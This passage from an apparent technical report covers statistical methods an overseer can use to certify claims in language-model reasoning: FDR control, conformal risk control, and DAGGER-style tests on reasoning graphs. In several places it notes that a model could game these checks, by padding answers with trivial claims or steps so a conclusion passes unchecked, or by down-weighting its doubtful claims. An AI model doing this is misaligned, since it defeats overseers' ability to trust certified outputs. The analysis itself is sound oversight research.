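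| Rank | Claim | p-value | Limit | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 0.011 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 0.044 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 8 | 0.048 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 9 | 0.055 | 0.06 | Yes |
| 7 | 6 | 0.081 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 7 | 0.120 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 10 | 0.300 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 4 | 0.650 | 0.10 | No |

The last p-value within its limit is the sixth, so the overseer certifies claims 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. Claim 5 passes even though its p-value exceeds its limit, because later p-values in the list are within theirs.

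To limit the per-output error rate to 10% instead, the overseer could use the Bonferroni method, which tests every claim at q/m = 0.01 and certifies two here. Hochberg's procedure, a less strict way to control the same rate, certifies three. The gap between Hochberg's limits and the Benjamini-Hochberg limits grows with the number of claims. In the middle of the ranking, the Benjamini-Hochberg limits are about 3 times Hochberg's for ten claims and 25 times for 100.

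If the overseer certifies every claim with a p-value of at most t, on average at most m × t wrong claims pass, even if all m claims are wrong. If r claims pass, m × t/r is a cautious estimate of the share that are wrong. At t = 0.055, six claims pass and the estimate is 10 × 0.055/6 = 9.2%. At t = 0.081, seven pass and the estimate is 11.6%, which is above q. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure certifies as many claims as possible while keeping this estimate at or below q.

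They also prove that, for independent p-values, the FDR is at most q times the share of all m claims that are wrong. If q is 10% and two of the ten claims are wrong, the FDR is therefore at most 2%. An overseer who knew that at most a fifth of the claims in any output were wrong could set q to 50% and still keep the FDR within 10%.

A small calibration set can be a problem for long outputs. With 199 labelled wrong claims, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005. In an output of 100 claims with q = 10%, the limit is 0.001 for the smallest p-value and rises to 0.005 only for the fifth smallest, so no claim can pass unless at least five do.

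### Dependence between the claims

Claims from the same output are rarely independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, prove that the procedure still works under a kind of positive dependence, in which a higher p-value for any wrong claim never makes high p-values for the other claims less likely. This condition seems plausible when a checker's mistakes share a source, such as a document it misread. It would be doubtful for a checker that ranks the claims against each other, because one claim could then look better only if another looked worse.

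If the overseer can't rule out such cases, they can divide q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which Benjamini and Yekutieli show makes the procedure valid under any dependence. The divisor is 2.9 for ten claims and 5.2 for 100. In the example, the overseer would then certify only claims 1 and 2. This correction is probably too cautious for most checkers. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the joint distribution that reaches the worst case "quite bizarre" and note that, for two negatively correlated normal test statistics, the excess error is very small at the usual levels.

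The procedure also doesn't use the reasoning graph, so it can certify a conclusion without certifying its premises unless the overseer uses a version designed for graphs.

### What the average hides

An FDR of 10% can describe two very different models. One model's outputs are entirely wrong one time in ten and otherwise perfect. The other model gets a tenth of the claims wrong in every output. FDP exceedance, the chance that the share of wrong claims is above a stated limit, tells them apart:

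| | One output in ten entirely wrong | Every output one-tenth wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FDR | 10% | 10% |
| Per-output error rate | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that the FDP is above 5% | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that the FDP is above 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Chance that the FDP is above 50% | 10% | 0% |

Someone who combines facts from many outputs may not care which model wrote them, but someone who relies on a single output probably does. For that person, the better model depends on the share of errors they can tolerate. The second model is safer if they can tolerate 10%, but useless if they can tolerate at most 5%.

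The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can produce the first pattern. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* gives an extreme example in which every null hypothesis is true and all the p-values are identical. For an overseer, this would mean ten wrong claims that all repeat one mistake. With q = 10%, the procedure certifies nothing 90% of the time and certifies all ten claims the other 10% of the time. The FDR meets the 10% target, even though every claim that gets certified is wrong.

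The chance that the FDP exceeds γ is at most the FDR divided by γ. With an FDR of 10%, then, at most 20% of outputs have more than half their certified claims wrong. But to guarantee by this bound that at most 10% of outputs have an FDP above 10%, the overseer would need an FDR of 1%.

It is usually better to control exceedance directly, using the previous section's rule for error-free outputs with a different definition of failure. A calibration output fails at a threshold if its FDP is above γ at that threshold or at any stricter one. The definition includes stricter thresholds because they can remove more claims, which can raise the FDP.

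### Outputs with fewer than ten claims

If an overseer keeps nine claims and one is wrong, the FDP is 11%. When the overseer keeps fewer than ten claims, an FDP of at most 10% therefore means no errors, so FDP exceedance with a 10% limit is the same as the per-output error rate. In general, a limit of γ allows up to γ × R (rounded down) wrong claims among R kept ones.

| Claims kept | Wrong claims allowed at a 10% limit | Wrong claims allowed at a 5% limit |
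|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 5 | 2 |
| 456 | 45 | 22 |

The length in the last row is the average for competition mathematics traces from one of the models that Lee and colleagues studied, with every segment counted as a claim. The solutions that Hittesdorf and colleagues filtered averaged only 7.3 claims. For most outputs of that length, replacing "no errors" with "at most 10% wrong" would change nothing.

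The FDR behaves differently because it averages the share of wrong claims across outputs. If every output has nine certified claims, and nine outputs in ten contain exactly one wrong claim, the FDR is 10% but the per-output error rate is 90%. An overseer can therefore meet an FDR limit on short outputs even when almost every output contains an error.

### Calibrating on the share

Language-model checkers often don't come with p-values that satisfy these conditions, but an overseer can calibrate a filter on the FDP of whole past outputs. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method of counting failures to losses that can take any value up to a fixed maximum. With the FDP as the loss, the overseer would use the most lenient threshold for which

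(1 + sum of the FDPs)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration outputs and α = 10%, the FDPs can total at most 9. This allows nine outputs that are entirely wrong, or 90 that are each one-tenth wrong. The rule for error-free outputs allows at most nine outputs to contain any error.

However, the proof of this method requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss, and the FDP does not always meet this requirement. Suppose an output has ten claims, one of them wrong, and the checker ranks the wrong claim as the second safest. Keeping all ten claims gives an FDP of 10%. A stricter threshold that keeps five gives 20%, one that keeps two gives 50%, and one that keeps only the safest gives zero.

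*Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this requirement, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. This can happen because an overseer who tries many thresholds may pick one that did well on the calibration set by luck. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses an example in which every threshold but the strictest is bad. Suppose there are 20 calibration outputs, the target is 20%, and each bad threshold has a 30% chance of a loss of 1 on any output. A bad threshold passes the rule if at most 3 of the 20 outputs incur the loss, which happens about 11% of the time. With 100 such thresholds with independent results, at least one almost certainly passes, and its true average loss is 30%. Real filters should do better, because neighbouring thresholds keep nearly the same claims, so chance tends to affect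 their results in the same way.

The simplest remedy is to replace each output's loss with its worst value at the current threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can be wasteful. In the ten-claim example, the overseer would record a loss of 50% for keeping all ten claims, although only 10% are wrong.

Aldirawi and colleagues instead add a safety margin for the number of thresholds tried. For a loss between 0 and 1, m thresholds and n independent calibration outputs, they prove that the average loss is at most α plus

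√(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))).

With 100 thresholds, the margin is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 outputs and 1.8 points for 10,000. An overseer with 1,000 outputs who wants an FDR of 10% would therefore calibrate at 4.4%. With fewer than about 320 outputs, the margin is larger than 10 points and the method can't guarantee an FDR of 10%.

Often the margin can be much smaller. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the correction needed depends on how much the loss changes when the user leaves one case out of the calibration set. In a test on 500 medical images, where the loss was the share of pixels marked as a polyp that weren't part of one, the estimated correction was only 0.007 percentage points. An image has so many pixels that this share changes smoothly with the threshold. An output with seven claims is less suited to a small correction,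 because its FDP jumps by at least 14 percentage points when the first wrong claim passes. The correction is also an estimate from resampled data, and Angelopoulos leaves proving its reliability to future work.

An overseer can also change how the model generates text instead of deleting claims afterwards. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a method that favours outputs whose claims have high factuality scores. A straightforward estimate of the loss isn't monotone here either, so the method needs its own calibration procedure. Its outputs stayed close to the chosen level of factuality and were more useful than filtered ones, especially when the claims depended strongly on each other.

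### Medical answers

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, search the thresholds in the opposite order. They start with the strictest, loosen it step by step, and stop before the average loss, adjusted as in the formula above, first exceeds α. This search can't reach a lenient threshold that passes by luck after a stricter one has failed. Most of their paper is about how far an AI agent can safely depart from its previous behaviour, but one experiment uses this search to control the FDR of medical answers.

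GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from before 2025, answered about 4,850 health questions. GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer. The checker's score was a model's stated confidence in the claim. The researchers calibrated on 70% of the questions and tested on the rest, repeating this for 25 random splits and 20 FDR targets from 0.5% to 10%.

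The average FDP stayed at or below the target at every level. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. The first alternative, the worst-value remedy described above, is stricter because it averages the outputs' worst values even though different outputs reach them at different thresholds. The second, Learn-then-Test, tests each threshold statistically and guarantees that, with high probability, the chosen one has an acceptable long-run FDR.

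This is encouraging for low targets. With about 3,400 calibration outputs and the 200 thresholds used here, the margin from Aldirawi and colleagues would be 3.2 points, which rules out any lower target. But the theorem in *Conformal Policy Control* assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, whereas the FDP jumps each time the threshold passes a claim's score. So the experiment is better evidence than the theorem that the method works for claims. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels, which came from a fairly weak model.

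### Image descriptions

In *IntroConformal*, Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026) control the same loss for models that describe images. To check each claim in a description, they ask the model that wrote it whether the claim is true of the image, and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They calibrated on 400 images per task and accepted a threshold if the average FDP plus a margin of 5.4 percentage points was at most 10%.

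That margin is large enough for one threshold fixed in advance, but the method can choose among up to 20,000. Atabuzzaman and colleagues correct for this and get a guaranteed limit of 17%, which holds with 90% probability. To guarantee 10%, they would need a margin of about 12 points, which is more than the limit itself. Trying only 100 thresholds would reduce the margin to 9.3 points, so an overseer with a small calibration set should choose a short list of thresholds beforehand.

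The table compares their checker with CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a text matches an image. Each row covers 100 test images. An emptied output counts as an FDP of zero, so the last column shows the average FDP divided by the share of outputs that were not empty.

| Task and model | Checker | Average FDP | Outputs emptied | Average FDP of non-empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 10.2% | 57% | 23.7% |
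| Everyday photographs, LLaVA-1.5 | Model's own yes or no | 5.4% | 25% | 7.2% |
| Everyday photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B | CLIP | 6.3% | 30% | 9.0% |
| Everyday photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B | Model's own yes or no | 3.6% | 0% | 3.6% |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP | 7.3% | 77% | 31.7% |
| Invoices, LLaVA-1.5 | Model's own yes or no | 7.5% | 40% | 12.5% |

Every average FDP is below the guaranteed 17%. But in the invoice descriptions that survived the CLIP filter, nearly a third of the claims were wrong on average. The two checkers have almost the same FDP on invoices, and only the last column shows that the second is much better for a reader. Empty outputs are still a problem when the guarantee limits the share of wrong claims instead of ruling them out, so an overseer should report the last column too.

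Random labelling mistakes made the filter stricter. When Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels for LLaVA-1.5's photograph descriptions, the average FDP fell from 5.4% to 1.2%, but the share of outputs from which the filter removed every claim rose from 25% to 53.5%. With 15% of labels flipped, that share reached 77%. Flipping labels marks some of the safest-looking claims as wrong, so the filter needs a higher threshold to meet its target. Systematic mistakes could make the filter more lenient instead, such as when the labeller and the checker both treat the same false claim as true.

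### Trivial claims and weights

The main objection to controlling the share of wrong claims is that true but trivial claims lower it without making the conclusion any safer. Suppose claim 4, the energy per cubic metre, is wrong and every other claim about the pump is right. Among the seven claims behind the recommendation, the share of wrong claims is 14%. Adding the three by-products lowers it to 10%, and adding 90 true remarks such as "the log has a column for dates" lowers it to 1%, but the recommendation remains just as unsupported.

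Padding can also help other claims pass. Suppose the 90 remarks, each with a p-value of 0.001, are added to the ten claims in the Benjamini-Hochberg example. Claim 6, with a p-value of 0.081, moves from 7th of 10 to 97th of 100, and its limit rises from 0.07 to 0.097. The overseer now certifies it, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. With enough padding, the procedure tests each of the original claims at nearly the full level q, as if there were no correction for multiple claims. A developer who rewards a model for a low share of errors could therefore end up teaching it to pad its answers.

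One reply is to weight claims by importance. The weighted FDP is the total weight of the wrong certified claims divided by the total weight of all certified claims, and the weighted FDR is its average. If each trivial remark has a weight of 0.01, each of the ten original claims has a weight of 1, and the overseer certifies everything, the error in claim 4 gives a weighted FDP of 1/10.9 = 9.2%. This is close to the 10% before padding.

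The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs only a small change. The limit for each claim becomes q times the total weight of the claims up to that rank, divided by the total weight of all claims. For claim 6 this gives 0.1 × 7.9/10.9 = 0.072, so the claim fails again. The overseer therefore certifies the same six original claims as before the padding, plus the 90 remarks. For a calibrated filter, the overseer can use the weighted FDP as the loss, but like the unweighted FDP, it isn't monotone and needs the same remedies.

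Weights counter padding only if the model can't choose them, since it could otherwise mark its doubtful claims as unimportant. The overseer can start by using the reasoning graph to give little weight to claims outside the conclusion's support set.

Even good weights don't make the share of wrong claims suitable for a single decision. If a conclusion rests on 20 equally important claims and one is wrong, the weighted FDP is 5%, which meets a 10% limit although the argument fails. The overseer could instead put all the weight on the conclusion and count it as wrong whenever its support set contains an error. The weighted FDP is then 1 if the overseer accepts a conclusion with such an error and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of all outputs for which this happens. That share is smaller than the conclusion-level error rate unless the overseer accepts every conclusion.

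## Testing claims in the order of the reasoning graph

In the padding example, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure let the overseer certify claim 6, the wasted energy, although claim 4, one of its premises, had a p-value of 0.65. Statisticians have developed tests that prevent this. In these tests, the overseer starts with the claims that rest on no other claim and tests each later claim only after certifying all its premises. The certified claims then always form an ancestor-closed set, and the overseer does not have to check anything that rests on a failed claim.

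### Tests built for gene sets

Most of these tests come from genetics. The Gene Ontology is a database that arranges biological processes in a graph from general to specific and links each process to a set of genes. The genes of a specific process also belong to the more general processes above it. *A shortcut for multiple testing on the directed acyclic graph* (Saunders, Stevens and Isom, 2014) describes a study of people in their nineties that tested 1,808 of these processes, fewer than the 45,164 genes, and linked 73 of the processes to long life.

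The null hypothesis for each process is that none of its genes behaves differently in the two groups. If a gene in a small set does behave differently, the null hypothesis is also false for every larger set that contains the gene. Ramdas and colleagues call this the strong heredity principle, which says that if a null hypothesis is false, the null hypotheses of all its parents are false too. A researcher who rejects the null for a small set but not for a larger set containing it has therefore reported inconsistent results.

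The first methods controlled the familywise, or per-output, error rate. Meinshausen published one for trees, where each hypothesis has at most one parent. *Multiple testing on the directed acyclic graph of gene ontology* (Goeman and Mansmann, 2008) handled graphs by starting at a layer the researcher chooses and working up and down from there. *A multiple testing method for hypotheses structured in a Directed Acyclic Graph* (Meijer and Goeman, 2015) extended Meinshausen's top-down approach to graphs.

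FDR control came more slowly. *Hierarchical False Discovery Rate-Controlling Methodology* (Yekutieli, 2008) gave a method for trees, but its proof covers only independent p-values. *On Procedures Controlling the FDR for Testing Hierarchically Ordered Hypotheses* (Lynch and Guo, 2016) proved control on trees under some forms of dependence, and *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2016) did so for straight chains. DAGGER, the method of Ramdas and colleagues, includes both as special cases and works on any directed acyclic graph. *A New Approach for Large Scale Multiple Testing* (Guo, Lynch and Romano, 2018) gives another method for graphs and proves that it controls the FDR for independent p-values.

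| Structure | Familywise error rate | FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Every step at level α, stopping at the first failure | Lynch and colleagues |
| Tree | Meinshausen | Yekutieli; Lynch and Guo |
| Graph | Goeman and Mansmann; Meijer and Goeman | DAGGER; Guo and colleagues |

### When a sound claim must have sound premises

Whether strong heredity holds for an argument depends on what the overseer means by a sound claim.

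| Meaning of "sound" | Must its premises be sound too? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is true | No | The plant should replace the pump, but the model puts the waste at 150,000 kWh instead of 120,000 |
| The claim's own step is correct | No | Claim 5 correctly multiplies running hours that claim 3 misread |
| The claim's own step and every claim it rests on are correct | Yes | None of the claims that rest on a misread log is sound |

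Only the third meaning satisfies strong heredity. Under that meaning, the null hypothesis is "this claim has not been established from sound premises". Hittesdorf and colleagues define a coherently factual claim as one that has been established from sound premises. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly draws an arrow only where answering one step requires the answer to another, so an error passes to every later step.

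Geneticists face the same choice when they test sets of genes. Saunders and colleagues exclude tests of whether a gene set is more active than the genes outside it, because a large set can fail such a test while a smaller set inside it passes. *Consensus Tree Estimation with False Discovery Control via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) combines several trees into one. Strong heredity generally fails in that setting, which is one reason the paper develops its own procedure.

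The third meaning also makes the checker's job harder. If claim 3 is based on a misreading of the log, a test at the 5% level must certify claim 5 no more than 5% of the time. A checker that looks only at the multiplication would certify claim 5 much more often.

Adding inherited errors to the calibration set fixes this on average but reduces power. Suppose half of the 199 wrong claims used for calibration are inherited errors whose own steps are flawless. Such a checker can't distinguish a new sound claim from these errors, so the claim's p-value would typically be about 0.25, and the overseer could certify very little. The ARES scores described earlier are better suited to this because they are low for both inherited and original errors.

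Gene sets have a second property that arguments lack. If a large set contains an active gene, at least one of the smaller sets that make it up must contain it too. Meijer and Goeman use this to make their test more powerful. But the conclusions drawn from a sound premise may all be flawed, so an overseer has to use the basic version of the test.

### How DAGGER sets its levels

DAGGER gives each claim its own level, based on how much of the argument rests on it. A leaf is a claim that supports no other claim, so the pump example has three leaves: the recommendation (7), the idle hours (9) and the monthly hours (10). The overseer computes two numbers for every claim, working backwards from the leaves:

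- The effective number of leaves, ℓ, is 1 for a leaf. Any other claim gets a share of the ℓ of each claim drawn directly from it, because every claim splits its ℓ equally among its premises.
- The effective number of nodes, m, works in the same way, except that each claim also adds 1 for itself.

For example, claim 6 has one leaf resting on it, so ℓ = 1 and m = 2. Half of each value goes to claim 4 and half to claim 5. Each of these two claims also adds 1 to its m for itself, so each has ℓ = 0.5 and m = 1 + 1 = 2.

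The overseer then tests the graph one depth at a time. Claims 1, 2 and 3 are at depth 1, and every other claim is one level deeper than its deepest premise. If all its premises have passed, claim i has the level

α × (ℓᵢ/L) × (mᵢ + r + s − 1)/mᵢ,

where L is the total number of leaves, s is the number of claims certified at earlier depths and r is the number certified at the current depth. To find r, the overseer takes the largest number for which at least r claims at that depth have p-values within their levels. If a premise has failed, the level is zero.

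The table applies this to the pump claims at α = 0.1, with the same p-values as in the Benjamini-Hochberg example.

| Depth | Claim | ℓ | m | Level | p-value | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.017 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.028 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 2.25 | 5 | 0.105 | 0.011 | Yes |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.650 | No |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.044 | Yes |
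| 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.048 | Yes |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.300 | No |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | Not tested | 0.081 | No |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.055 | Yes |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | Not tested | 0.120 | No |

Claim 3 has the highest significance level at depth 1 because most of the other claims rest on it. The overseer certifies the same six claims as with Benjamini-Hochberg, but here the failure of claim 4 rules out claims 6 and 7 regardless of their p-values.

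If the evidence for claim 4 were stronger, with a p-value of 0.03 instead of 0.65, the two methods would give different results. Benjamini-Hochberg would certify seven claims, leaving out claims 6 and 7. DAGGER would certify nine, including the recommendation, whose p-value of 0.12 is below its level of 0.30. The recommendation gets the highest level because DAGGER tests it last, and levels rise as the overseer certifies more claims.

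### Why the FDR stays below α

The proof allows for the worst that can happen after a wrong claim passes. If claim i is wrong, everything that rests on it might also be wrong, and the overseer might certify all of it. Claim i and its share of the later claims then add at most mᵢ wrong claims to a total of at least mᵢ + r + s − 1 certified ones. Their share of the total is therefore at most

mᵢ/(mᵢ + r + s − 1).

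The last factor in the level is the reciprocal of this fraction, so the chance that claim i passes times the largest share of errors it could cause is at most α × ℓᵢ/L. If a claim is sound, errors can come only from the claims drawn from it, and their limits add up to the same amount. The effective leaves of the starting claims sum to L, so the total is at most α.

Ramdas and colleagues prove this for every directed acyclic graph, whether or not strong heredity holds. An overseer can therefore use DAGGER with a checker that judges only each claim's own step, but the FDR then includes only original errors. To include inherited errors, the overseer needs p-values that are valid for them too.

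The multiplication above treats r and s as fixed, although they depend on the p-values. The full proof covers p-values that are independent or positively dependent in the sense described earlier. For any other dependence, Ramdas and colleagues lower the levels with a correction like that of Benjamini and Yekutieli. This correction reduces the recommendation's level from 0.33 to 0.21 when all nine other claims are certified, but it doesn't change the levels on a straight chain.

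### The gene-ontology simulations

Ramdas and colleagues tested DAGGER on the 4,952-node Gene Ontology graph and on a 494-node part of it. They randomly made between 15% and 95% of the leaves null. They made every other node null only if all its children were, which guaranteed strong heredity. In one setting, the p-values were independent and the evidence was strongest for the most general processes. The target false discovery rate was 20%, and they repeated each setting 100 times.

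Benjamini-Hochberg found the most true effects, as expected for a method that can reject a hypothesis anywhere in the graph. With many null hypotheses, DAGGER found more true effects than two earlier graph methods for the FDR, and all the FDR methods found more than the methods that control the familywise error rate. The comparison with LORD, a method for hypotheses that arrive one at a time, is less clear, because Ramdas and colleagues write both that DAGGER was more powerful in all their experiments and that LORD did better on the full graph.

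In a separate simulation with two layers of 100 hypotheses, DAGGER beat Benjamini-Hochberg. The evidence was much stronger in the top layer, and rejections there made the test levels in the bottom layer less strict. An argument might have this pattern if its premises are figures that the checker can look up and its later steps are harder to judge.

They also applied DAGGER to gene activity in 72 leukaemia patients, using a graph of 307 processes. At a target of 0.1%, it rejected 195 null hypotheses assuming positive dependence and 177 with the correction for any dependence. The correction therefore lost fairly few rejections on this graph.

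Some of the advantage of top-down testing in genetics won't carry over to arguments. *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* (2026) simulated a tree of 256 leaves with only 10 observations each. Testing the leaves directly found 0.03 real effects per run on average, while testing from the top identified 5.2 groups that contained effects. A group can be easier to test because it pools its members' data. A premise does not pool the evidence for its conclusions this way, and the overseer still has to check the premise separately.

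### The last step of a chain

Suppose an argument is a straight chain of ten claims, each drawn from the one before. There is one leaf, so ℓ = L = 1 for every claim. At step i there are 11 − i claims left, including the current one, and the overseer has certified i − 1. DAGGER's formula then gives the level

α × 10/(11 − i).

Lynch and colleagues had already proved that these levels work on a chain under any dependence among the p-values. They also proved that the levels iα/(1 + (i − 1)α) work when the p-values are independent or negatively dependent. The table compares both sets of levels with a familywise test at α = 0.1.

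| Step | FDR, any dependence | FDR, independent or negatively dependent | Familywise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

In the second column, the tenth claim has a level of 1. A p-value is never above 1, so if the first nine claims pass, the overseer certifies the conclusion without any evidence for the final step.

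This is correct for the FDR. If the first nine claims are sound and only the conclusion is wrong, certifying all ten gives an FDP of 10%, which is the limit. The levels are no looser than the FDR allows, and Lynch and colleagues show that raising any one of them would break the guarantee, even under positive dependence.

Someone who acts on the conclusion can face a much higher error rate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 such chains, the first nine claims are always sound and certified, and the last step is wrong in 300 of them. DAGGER certifies all 1,000 conclusions. The FDR is 3%, well within the limit, but the conclusion-level error rate is 30%, the same as with no check on the final step. If the overseer tests that step at 0.1 instead, on average at most 30 flawed conclusions pass. If all 700 sound ones also pass, the conclusion-level error rate is about 4%.

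Longer chains have more unchecked steps. With 100 claims and α = 0.1, the last ten have a level of 1. The problem is smaller when an argument has by-products, because they take up part of the error allowance. In the pump example, once the other nine claims have passed, the recommendation's level is

0.1 × (1/3) × (1 + 1 + 9 − 1)/1 = 0.33.

If only the recommendation is wrong, it can pass up to a third of the time. This adds only 3.3 percentage points to the FDR, because the recommendation is one claim in ten, but the plant would still act on a bad recommendation.

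If all the other claims have passed, a final claim has a level of α times the number of claims divided by the number of leaves. A model could exploit this by adding trivial steps. Adding 20 obviously sound steps between the existing ones would give the pump argument 30 claims but still only three leaves, and the recommendation would pass with no evidence. The 90 separate remarks from the earlier padding example instead lower the recommendation's level, to about 0.11, because each one is a leaf.

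Controlling FDP exceedance has the same weakness. *Smoothed Nested Testing on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Loper, Lei and colleagues, 2019) does this by running a familywise test and then adding claims until they make up the permitted share of the total. With a 10% limit, an overseer who has certified nine claims may add one more without evidence, and in a chain of ten that claim is the conclusion.

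DAGGER also guarantees that the FDR is at most α among all claims down to any given depth, but the deepest claims are a small part of that total. *Hypotheses on a tree* (2021) makes a similar point about earlier FDR methods, which control the rate over all discoveries and so don't let a researcher interpret each layer separately. The paper finds familywise control easier to interpret across layers, though often too strict for exploratory research.

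### A familywise test on the same graph

Meijer and Goeman's method also works from the premises down, but it never tests a claim at a level above α. Each uncertified leaf starts with a weight of 1. The weight moves back through the uncertified claims, splitting equally wherever a claim has several uncertified premises, until it reaches claims with no uncertified premises. A claim's level is α times its weight, divided by the number of uncertified leaves. The overseer recalculates the levels after each round of certifications.

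At α = 0.1, claims 1, 2 and 3 have levels of 0.008, 0.017 and 0.075, and all three pass. Claims 4 and 5 then have levels of 0.017, and claims 8 and 10 have levels of 0.033. None of these four passes, so the overseer certifies three claims, whereas DAGGER certified six. Lowering the p-value of claim 4 to 0.03 makes no difference here.

Even if all the other claims had passed, the level for the recommendation would be 0.1, compared with 0.33 for DAGGER. If claims 9 and 10 had both failed, it would be 0.033.

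The proof relies on *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012), which gives two conditions for a step-by-step test. A claim's level must never fall as the overseer certifies more claims, and the levels of all claims that could still be wrong must add up to at most α. Meijer and Goeman need strong heredity to show that their method meets the first condition.

The overseer can still use a checker that judges only each claim's own step. Every claim certified before the first wrong one is sound, so the first wrong claim certified must have sound premises and contain an original error. The proof therefore needs valid p-values only for original errors, but the guarantee also covers inherited errors. DAGGER has this advantage on chains and trees but not on general graphs, where its proof also uses the p-value of a claim like claim 6 when one of its premises is wrong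 and the other is sound.

This argument applies to Meijer and Goeman's all-parents rule, which tests a claim only after all its premises have passed. Under their any-parent rule, the overseer can test a claim after certifying just one premise, and if the claim passes, its other premises count as certified too. For example, the overseer could test claim 6 after certifying only claim 5, and if claim 6 passed, claim 4 would be certified without being checked. This makes sense for gene sets, because an active gene in a small set is also in the larger ones. But a correct calculation in claim 6 is no evidence that claim 4 is right, so an overseer with a step-by-step checker should require all the premises to pass.

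On a straight chain, the familywise test uses the full α at every step, as in the last column of the table above. A wrong claim can pass only if the first wrong claim passes, which happens with probability at most α. On a branching graph, the overseer has to divide α among the branches, including by-products such as the idle hours. Someone who needs only the recommendation can avoid dividing α by using the intersection-union test, which tests each of claims 1 to 7 at the full 0.1.

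Some other familywise tests also use graphs, but their arrows show where a hypothesis's share of α goes after the researcher rejects that hypothesis. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025) extends these tests to e-values, another measure of evidence. A reasoning graph can't simply replace the graph in such a test, because a claim could receive a share of α from one certified premise while another premise is still unchecked.

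### Using later claims as evidence for earlier ones

Loper and colleagues try to recover some power by smoothing, which combines each hypothesis's p-value with those of all its descendants. Under strong heredity, if a hypothesis is null, all its descendants are null too, so small p-values among the descendants are evidence against the hypothesis. They prove that the smoothed p-values can be used in Meijer and Goeman's test, in DAGGER and in their own method for FDP exceedance. The original p-values must be independent under the null, or come from positively correlated normal observations that the researcher averages.

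Smoothing could go badly wrong with a checker that judges each step separately. Suppose the model makes a mistake in claim 8, the pump's daily running hours, and then correctly subtracts the wrong figure from 24 to get the idle hours in claim 9. The checker is doubtful about claim 8 and gives it a p-value of 0.30, but gives the correct subtraction a p-value of 0.01. Fisher's method, one of the ways Loper and colleagues combine p-values, multiplies the two to get q = 0.003 and computes

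q × (1 − ln q) = 0.02.

Claim 8 now passes at the 5% level because the model subtracted correctly from a wrong number. Smoothing is safe only if the checker gives inherited errors high p-values and those p-values meet the dependence conditions. This is hard when an inherited error and its source come from the same misread document.

### Applying these tests to language models

No published study appears to have used DAGGER or Meijer and Goeman's test on the claims in a language model's reasoning, so the case for using them is inferred from the theorems and from simulations in genetics. The closest work on language models, by Rubin-Toles et al. and Wang et al., also returns ancestor-closed sets, but it calibrates one threshold on whole past outputs instead of testing the claims in sequence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (2026) uses a chain test on model-written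 programs, but its hypotheses are about possible thresholds for removing parts of a program, so passing a test does not certify any particular line of code.

An overseer needs the complete reasoning graph before running these tests, because the level for each claim depends on how many later claims rest on it. Ramdas and colleagues leave graphs that grow during testing to future work. The graph also has to be accurate. If the annotator misses the arrow from claim 3 to claim 5, the overseer can certify the pump's yearly consumption after rejecting the running hours used to calculate it. DAGGER's limit on the share of original errors would still hold, since the theorem covers any graph fixed before testing, but the overseer would have certified a claim without certifying all its premises.

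## When only the conclusion is read or acted on

A limit on the share of wrong claims applies to the whole set the overseer certified, but many readers use only part of that set. Suppose the model gets every figure about the pump right, then misreads the plant's rule and wrongly advises keeping the pump. The overseer certifies all ten claims, and only claim 7 is wrong.

| Claims the reader uses | Wrong claims | FDP |
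|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| End points (7, 9 and 10) | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| The recommendation (7) | 1 of 1 | 100% |

An end point here is a certified claim that no other certified claim depends on. A 10% limit on the FDP holds for the first reader but not for the other two.

### Why selection raises the share of wrong claims

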